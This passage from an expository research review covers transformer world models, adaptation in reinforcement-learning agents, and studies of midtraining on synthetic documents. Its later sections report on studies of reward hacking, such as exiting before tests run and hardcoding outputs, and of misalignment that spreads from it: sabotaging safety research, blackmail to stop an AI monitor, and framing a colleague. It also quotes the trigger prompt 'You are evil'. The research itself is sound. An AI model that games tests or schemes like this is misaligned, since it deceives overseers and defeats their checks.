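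To see what the model had learned instead, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it on forces from a larger set of simulated systems and ran a symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. For one sample of solar systems, the best formula for the model's predictions was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

and for another it was

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

Five samples gave five different formulas, all physically meaningless. The same program produced Newton's law every time with a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

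This comparison is partly unfair because the planets' positions contain almost no information about their masses, which Newton's formula requires and the comparison model received directly. A planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, and the simulations left out the pull between planets. But two other results answer most of this objection. In the test on our solar system, the researchers rescaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which cancels the masses, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose paths do depend on both masses, and the recovered formula, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, was still wrong.

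Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model had learned many local rules of thumb for predicting orbits rather than a single law. The model seems to contain no single exponent that a developer could change from 2 to 3, so new data about gravity would have to correct its rules of thumb one by one. A language model trained on documents about inverse-cube gravity could at least apply the new law to physics problems.

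*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) seeks to explain why the force never emerged by examining the assumptions built into the transformer. Vafa and colleagues mention earlier work in which a different kind of network recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbits, after its designers had built his laws of motion into it. The failure therefore doesn't apply to neural networks in general, but it shows that a model with near-perfect predictions may not contain the right law to edit.

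### Probing by further training

Vafa and colleagues' general method, the inductive bias probe, tests a model's inductive bias, which is its tendency to give some answers over others when the data allow several. They fine-tune copies of the model on many small datasets and examine how each copy generalizes to new cases. A model that has learned the Othello board should tend to give answers that depend on the board.

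For Othello, the researchers made 100 datasets of 100 examples each. In each one, they assigned every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a copy of the model to predict the label from the list of moves. They then measured two things on new lists:

- Respecting state means giving the same label to two lists of moves that lead to the same board.
- Distinguishing state means giving different labels, across the datasets, to lists that lead to different boards.

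A model that always answered 1 would respect state perfectly but would not distinguish one state from another. On both scales, 1 is the best score and 0 means the predictions carry no information about the board.

Their transformer, pre-trained on Othello, scored 0.70 for respecting state (treating equal boards alike) and 0.62 for distinguishing it (telling different boards apart). The same network without pre-training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict legal moves had made it no better at the first and worse at the second. Pre-training improved four other types of network at respecting state but made them worse at distinguishing it.

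The models tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. Models fine-tuned to write out the whole board often produced one that contained errors but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. Pre-training had rewarded the models only for predicting legal moves, which doesn't require telling such boards apart.

These results and the earlier ones can both be true, because the tests measure different things. In the earlier experiments, probes read the board from Othello-GPT almost perfectly, and changing this internal board changed the model's moves. This showed that a model can compute the board and use it to choose a move. The inductive bias probe measures whether further training builds on that board when the task changes, and it may build on something simpler. Models that scored better on the probe also did better when fine-tuned on other questions about the board,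 such as which colour had more discs. A developer who plans to revise a model by fine-tuning needs evidence about what further training will build on.

### When one part of the environment changes

Some agents have an explicit world model, in which f is a separate network that also predicts rewards. The agent plans by trying out actions in this network before it acts. Engineers can train f directly, so it should be easier to revise.

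*The LoCA Regret* (2020) introduced a test of this, local change adaptation (LoCA), modelled on experiments with rodents and people. In a later, simplified version, the agent first learns which of two goals gives the larger reward. That goal's reward then drops.

| | Reward at goal 1 | Reward at goal 2 | Where the agent trains | Where researchers test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 4 | 2 | Everywhere | Everywhere |
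| After the change | 1 | 2 | Only near goal 1 | Everywhere |

After the change, the agent can't leave the area around goal 1 during training, so it never revisits goal 2. It should still head for goal 2 when a test starts anywhere outside that area. To do so, it has to correct one number in its world model, remember everything else and make a new plan with the corrected model.

*The LoCA Regret* found that MuZero, an agent that had set records on Atari games, adapted poorly to a change in its environment on a simple task. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) reported that PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that learn world models from images, also adapted poorly.

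Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, traced much of the problem to the replay buffer, a store of the agent's past experience. The agent trains its world model on random samples from this buffer so that it doesn't forget places it hasn't visited lately. When the buffer is full, each new sample normally replaces the oldest.

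With a large buffer, which still contained many samples from before the change, DreamerV2 estimated the reward at goal 1 as about 2.5, which is what a model would learn from an equal mixture of old 4s and new 1s. Because 2.5 is more than the reward of 2 at goal 2, the agent had no reason to switch goals. With a small buffer, the model correctly estimated the reward at goal 1 as about 1, but the new samples had replaced all the others and the model had forgotten the reward at goal 2.

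Their solution is to forget locally. Before the main training, a small network f_θ learns to give similar vectors to states that are one action apart. The distance between two states s and sᵢ is then

d(s, sᵢ) = ‖f_θ(s) − f_θ(sᵢ)‖

When a new sample arrives, the program finds all samples in the buffer within a set distance of it. If there are too many, it deletes the oldest of them. New samples near goal 1 therefore replace old ones near goal 1, and the samples from goal 2 remain.

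With this buffer, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a simpler agent all came close to the best possible performance after the change, while the same agents with ordinary buffers did not. The local buffer was also much smaller. In a task where an underpowered car must climb a hill, it held about 30,000 samples, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer. In a small grid world, the largest ordinary buffers worked for a while, when new samples outnumbered stale ones and some samples from other parts of the grid remained. Performance then declined.

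*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) tests replacing the single world model with partial ones in the same setting. It confirms that the standard versions of PlaNet and Dreamer fail after the environment changes.

### When the rules of movement change

These experiments changed only a reward. The way the agent moved through its environment stayed the same, so the hardest part of f never needed revision. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues point out that their method would need more work if those movements changed, because the distances between states could change too. For example, a new wall can put two neighbouring squares many steps apart, but a distance network trained before the wall was added would still predict a short distance between them.

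Two papers from September 2026 study changes in the dynamics themselves. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training on an agent's full history with training only on recent data, under permanent changes, recurring changes and no change. The usefulness of the old data depends on the size of the change and whether it recurs. After a permanent change, old samples can slow adaptation, but deleting them may discard experience that still applies. The paper also estimates the size of permanent changes from how a robot's actuators respond, which a real robot could measure without knowing the true physics.

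The agent in *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) monitors its prediction errors. When they indicate that the dynamics have changed, it discards stale samples and refits its world model, but keeps its encoder, the network that turns observations into the vectors used for prediction. The paper compares this with restarting the dynamics model from scratch.

Keeping the encoder means keeping the agent's concepts and revising the laws stated in terms of them. That should greatly reduce how much the agent has to relearn when the old concepts still fit. But suppose every box in a warehouse used to weigh the same, and now some are heavier and move differently when pushed. An encoder that had never needed to represent weight might give a light box and a heavy one the same vector. If the encoder stayed fixed, the dynamics model could not predict both correctly from that vector alone, however much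 new data it was trained on.

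## Can training on a new belief break an old association?

Vafa and colleagues tested what a model had learned about Othello by training it further and examining how it generalised. The same approach can test a belief. Suppose training rewards a model for taking pens from an office. A model that regards this as theft may start stealing other things, while one that believes the office gives its pens away should learn only to take pens. If a model had come to believe from documents that the pens were free, and the training still led it to steal other things, the new belief would have left the old association between taking pens and stealing in place.

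Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, use a formula for this kind of comparison. If T measures how strongly a model shows some trait, the effect of the documents on later generalisation is

[T(documents, then training) − T(documents only)] − [T(training only) − T(neither)]

For example, suppose the training raises a model's rate of theft from 5 to 30 percent, but only from 5 to 10 percent if the model has read the documents first. The increase is 5 points with the documents and 25 without them, a difference of 5 − 25 = −20 points, so the documents prevented most of the spread.

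### Reward hacking and inoculation prompting

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scoring is often imperfect. For instance, if a program checks code by running tests, a model can write code that exits with a success signal before any test runs. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Learning to reward hack can make a model misbehave much more widely, as training on insecure code can. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes experiments by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that learned to hack coding tasks also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims. The models seem to associate reward hacking with being a bad AI in general, perhaps through persona features like those Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o.

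Inoculation prompting is meant to stop this spread. During training, the developer tells the model that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable or even requested, then removes the instruction afterwards. One explanation is that the instruction already makes the behaviour likely, so training has less to change in the model's general character. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on harmless traits by training a model on answers that were both playful and brief while asking it for brief ones. Without that request, the trained model was still almost as playful as one trained with a neutral prompt, but it showed hardly any brevity. How strongly a prompt brought out a trait before training also predicted how training with that prompt would change the trait.

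But the model still learns the behaviour. In a separate paper with the same main title, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code under a prompt that called the assistant malicious and evil. The models behaved well under ordinary prompts, but the prompt "You are evil" brought back the malicious answers, and prompts that mentioned writing code also did so to some extent.

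Inoculation prompting also requires control over the later training, and the prompt can speed up the hacking it is meant to make harmless. Jose and Stastny therefore asked whether synthetic documents could give a model the same reassurance before that training.

### A belief that survives every challenge

Jose and Stastny used SDF to train Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents, or 200 million tokens, set in a world where developers value reward hacking because it reveals flaws in their tests. They used much the same training recipe as Slocum and colleagues.

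The training succeeded on the usual tests of belief depth. The trained model expressed the belief much more often than the original, even when challenged. It also judged examples of reward hacking from the later training more favourably than the original model did, whether the researchers presented them as its own answers or another AI's.

They then trained both models by reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so honest solutions would fail. The system prompt described two hacks: exiting before the tests ran and writing the expected outputs directly into the code. They repeated the training four times with the document-trained model and five times with the original. The models that learned to hack did so almost every time by the end of training.

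Jose and Stastny measured misalignment by averaging ten scores. Eight came from Petri, a tool in which one language model draws the tested model into difficult situations and a judge rates the tested model's conduct. The other two came from invented office scenarios. In Monitor Disruption, the model can use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect misaligned AI. In Frame Colleague, it can fabricate a legal violation by a human trader so that the firm expands the AI's role.

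The documents made the spread worse. After learning to hack, the document-trained models scored 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the original model after the same training. Of the 126 ways to divide the nine runs into groups of four and five, only one gives a difference this large in this direction, so the p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008. Inoculation prompts, by contrast, kept the original model's score close to that of models that had never learned to hack. They also helped the document-trained model, although one of the two prompts worked unreliably.

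The document-trained models learned to hack sooner, but this doesn't explain the difference. The training algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score better than the rest. Once every attempt is a successful hack, they all score the same and the model has almost nothing more to learn, so misalignment stopped rising when hacking reached its maximum.

Monitor Disruption complicates the comparison, and the table leaves it out. Before any reinforcement learning, the documents alone raised the model's score on it from about 0 to about 0.9. That increase adds roughly 0.09 to the average of ten scores. Jose and Stastny don't know why this happened, and they note that critics have called this type of scenario unrealistic.

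| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to hack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 0.265 | 0.298 | +0.033 |
| Trained on the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | +0.134 |

With these scores, the formula gives 0.134 − 0.033, or about +0.10, whereas successful inoculation would give a negative number. When the researchers trained the document-trained model on a version of the coding problems it couldn't hack, its score rose only to 0.334, so most of the increase came from hacking rather than reinforcement learning in general.

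The table also shows that hacking barely changed the original model's nine scores, so the documents had little misalignment to prevent. The result is therefore better evidence that the documents created or strengthened an association than that they failed to break a strong one.

### Adding an association

Jose and Stastny also tested whether documents could create an association the model didn't have. Learning to hack rewards did not noticeably change how often the original Llama gave reasons based on consequentialism, the view that only outcomes determine whether an action is right. They generated about 19,000 documents (59 million tokens) set in a world where AI systems that hack rewards also tend to reason as consequentialists, including a museum label about the discovery of this pattern.

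The documents alone did not make the model much more consequentialist. But after it learned to hack, it gave consequentialist reasons much more often than the original model did after the same training. The documents had therefore changed what the model learned from later training, which is what the test of a changed belief requires.

Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF, at this scale, can add an association but can't override an existing one of similar depth. They recognise that this contrast is simplified, since the documents in favour of hacking were also meant to add an association, between hacking and helpfulness.

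A simpler explanation for both results may be that the model associates whatever the documents mention together, even if they deny the connection. One of the documents in favour of hacking, written as a magazine article from 2035, presents it "not as a symptom of misalignment" but as useful information. A model could learn to associate hacking with misalignment from thousands of such passages. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence for a similar problem, called negation neglect, in which models trained on documents struggle to learn negated and conditional statements.

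The two explanations predict different results in an experiment that nobody seems to have run. Researchers could first implant the association between hacking and consequentialism, then train the model on documents that deny it. These documents should break the association if only deep associations from pre-training resist change, but if denial itself is the problem, they should fail even against an association formed within the last few million tokens of training.

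The documents may also have had the wrong content for this purpose. The magazine article praises AI systems that find loopholes and report them to their developers rather than exploiting them silently. But the reinforcement learning rewarded passing the tests whether or not the model reported anything, so a model that fully believed the article might regard its own silent hacking as the bad kind. The model judged similar answers favourably, which counts against this explanation, but Jose and Stastny agree that documents about the particular hacks might have worked better. Their inoculation prompts were more direct. One told the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script, and the other that reward hacking was helpful and aligned in this case.

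### A new word for misbehaviour

O'Brien and colleagues tried to add an association that would contain the damage, instead of denying an old one. They gave a model with 120 billion weights a new token, "quarantine_token", with no previous meaning. They trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that behave badly in a mode with that name and well everywhere else. This was done in midtraining, the stage of training on documents after pre-training but before the model becomes an assistant.

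After the model had general training as an assistant, the researchers fine-tuned it on dangerous medical, financial and sports advice, with the new token in the system prompt. They then tested it without the token.

| Training | Dangerous advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompts, no documents | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Same prompts, after the documents | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The documents made a large difference, which fits the idea that adding an association is easier than removing one. Ordinary inoculation prompting, which uses no special documents, did even better on dangerous advice and about as well on broader misalignment.

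The content of the documents explains only part of the effect. Documents about harmless behaviour in the new mode, such as turning every conversation to baking, lowered broader misalignment by about 13 points on average, compared with about 20 for documents about unsafe behaviour. The misalignment was also not fully confined to prompts with the mode's special token. When O'Brien and colleagues instead told the model in ordinary English that it was in "quarantine mode", its broader misalignment rose from 0.17 to 0.37.

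Unlike Jose and Stastny, they kept the token in the prompt throughout the harmful training, so their results don't show that documents alone can protect a model from training that its developer doesn't control.

### Would more training have worked?

An obvious explanation for Jose and Stastny's result is that they used too little training data. Their documents contained 200 million tokens, while pre-training uses hundreds of billions or trillions. *Alignment Pretraining* cites work in which models resisted further training and reverted to tendencies they had learned in pre-training. But 59 million tokens were enough to create the association with consequentialism, so if 200 million were too few, overriding an old association must take more data than creating a new one.

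More documents do not reliably help, either. O'Brien and colleagues varied the amount of training text from 10 million to 1.8 billion tokens. Misalignment was lowest at 300 million tokens, with scores of 0.26 for dangerous advice and 0.19 for broader misalignment. At 1.8 billion tokens, the scores were 0.38 and 0.26. The team suggests that too many documents may make the descriptions of bad behaviour more prominent than the condition attached to them.

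Jose and Stastny also used LoRA, which changes the weights less freely than full training does. O'Brien and colleagues updated all the weights during midtraining, as did Baines and colleagues, and both teams still found fragile effects. LoRA is therefore less likely to be the whole explanation, though neither team repeated the reward-hacking experiment with full training.

A stronger concern is that the results may depend on the choice of model. O'Brien and colleagues' method worked poorly in a model with 30 billion weights and only partly in one with 550 billion. They had tuned it for the 120-billion-weight model, so their settings may explain the difference better than size does. Jose and Stastny tested one model in one training environment, and a model with a stronger prior association between hacking and misalignment might respond differently. The benefit of inoculation prompting, which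 they used for comparison, is also unsettled. They report that Satvik Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from it in the models that team tested.

### New associations can be fragile too

Baines and colleagues used an invented world to avoid interference from pre-training. Their models assign crews to trading ships, either by choosing the cheapest crew or by following a charter that ranks crews by qualifications and past work, regardless of price. They trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit.

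The researchers then trained both models on the same 8,192 examples, in which the two rules gave the same answer. On test cases where the rules gave different answers, the first model followed the charter 90 percent of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time, so the documents had determined what each model learned from the examples.

Changing 164 of those examples, or 2 percent, to favour the other rule undid much of this. The charter model's score fell from 90 to 13 percent and the profit model's from 92 to 46 percent. In conversation, the altered charter model's answers still showed about as much knowledge of the charter, and support for it, as before.

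The 164 deciding examples carried more weight than their small share of the data suggests, because the other 8,028 fit both rules and gave no reason to prefer either. In the charter model's case, the profit rule fit all 8,192 examples and the charter rule fit only 8,028, so a careful learner might well switch rules on that evidence. It is more worrying that the model's statements did not reveal the switch.

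Reinforcement learning weakened the association even without contrary examples. In a 26-billion-weight version of Gemma 4, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points over a comparison model after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. A version that did write out its reasoning often applied ideas from the charter, sometimes word for word, but still chose the cheapest crew.

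A rule could also fade when later examples left it out. Baines and colleagues taught models about "Python 4", an imaginary programming language, and then fine-tuned them on code that used four of its eight special rules. The models then used those four rules more often and the other four less often. In the largest model, use of the omitted rules fell from 74.6 to 49.6 percent. An association therefore doesn't last just because it is new. The association with consequentialism in Jose and Stastny's work may have lasted because nothing in the coding problems competed with it.

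### Cream cheese and American values

Chloe Li and colleagues (2026) introduced a related method called model spec midtraining, which trains a model on documents about the principles behind its intended behaviour before fine-tuning it on examples. In one experiment, the documents linked a liking for cream cheese either to pro-American values or to affordability. The researchers then trained the models to like cream cheese, and the values the models adopted depended on which documents had been used. As with consequentialism and reward hacking, there was no strong association beforehand between liking cream cheese and either set of values.

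Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models and applied their formula to both American values and affordability. Of the 12 results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five showed no detectable effect. Llama, for example, scored +0.160 for American values, but its −0.040 for affordability was too close to zero to count as an effect. Some models became more pro-American from the documents alone, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have wrongly attributed that change to the cheese training. These results weaken Li and colleagues' finding but don't refute it, because each condition had only one training run and some of the original data was unavailable.

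The method looked better when the aim was to reinforce good behaviour. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned the 32-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 after replacing 2 percent of the examples with ones that broke the principles. Misaligned behaviour rose to 0.31 with the documents and 0.65 without them. At 20 percent, the model with the documents reached 0.67, the same as before any of this training, so the documents had only delayed the change.

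### Stories about good and bad AI

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, Tomek Korbak and colleagues tested midtraining in a more realistic setting. They trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose well, and another copy on the same number about systems that choose badly. Each set contained about 340 million tokens. A third copy was trained on neither set. All three then went through training in mathematics, coding and other reasoning, but no safety training.

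On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the models ranked as expected, but the differences were small. On most conversational tests, the models trained on the two sets of documents did about equally well, and both matched or beat the model trained on neither. On a benchmark about concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about bad AI did better than the one trained on documents about good AI. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

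OpenAI suggests that the documents made alignment a more prominent topic for the model, whatever the AI systems in them did. Jose and Stastny found the reverse, with approving documents leading to worse behaviour, but in both studies the attitude expressed in the documents predicted their effect poorly. The studies reached different conclusions about how long the effects of midtraining last, partly because very different training followed it. OpenAI's later stage covered many reasoning tasks and was not designed to trigger one particular association, so its results are better evidence about whether a general tendency survives than about whether an old association can be broken.

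Khursheed and colleagues (2026) came closer to Jose and Stastny's question by trying to prevent the misalignment that can follow from training a model to help with any request. According to Jose and Stastny, adding SDF to fine-tuning on conversations that reflect a set of principles did not improve results. Models trained with SDF added were more likely to misbehave under particular prompts than models trained on the conversations alone.

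### Preferences and facts

Training on conversations may change behaviour more readily than training on documents. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a 2026 workshop paper, compares the two. Training on liberal or conservative conversations shifted a model's answers to political questions, though less so on more distant topics, and also influenced its behaviour on a test of gender bias. SDF about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses changed the model's attitude when it was asked about those subjects directly, but not its behaviour on related tasks.

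The second result conflicts with Slocum and colleagues' finding that implanted facts affect tasks several steps away. The tasks' different requirements may explain this. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F needs that number to program an oven, whereas a fact about factory farming changes a decision only if the model also cares about animals and treats the fact as a reason to act. The workshop comparison also varies the subject, format and test together, so it can't show that preferences spread further than facts. A fairer experiment would teach the same view about factory farming to one model as a preference and to another as a fact, using conversations for both.
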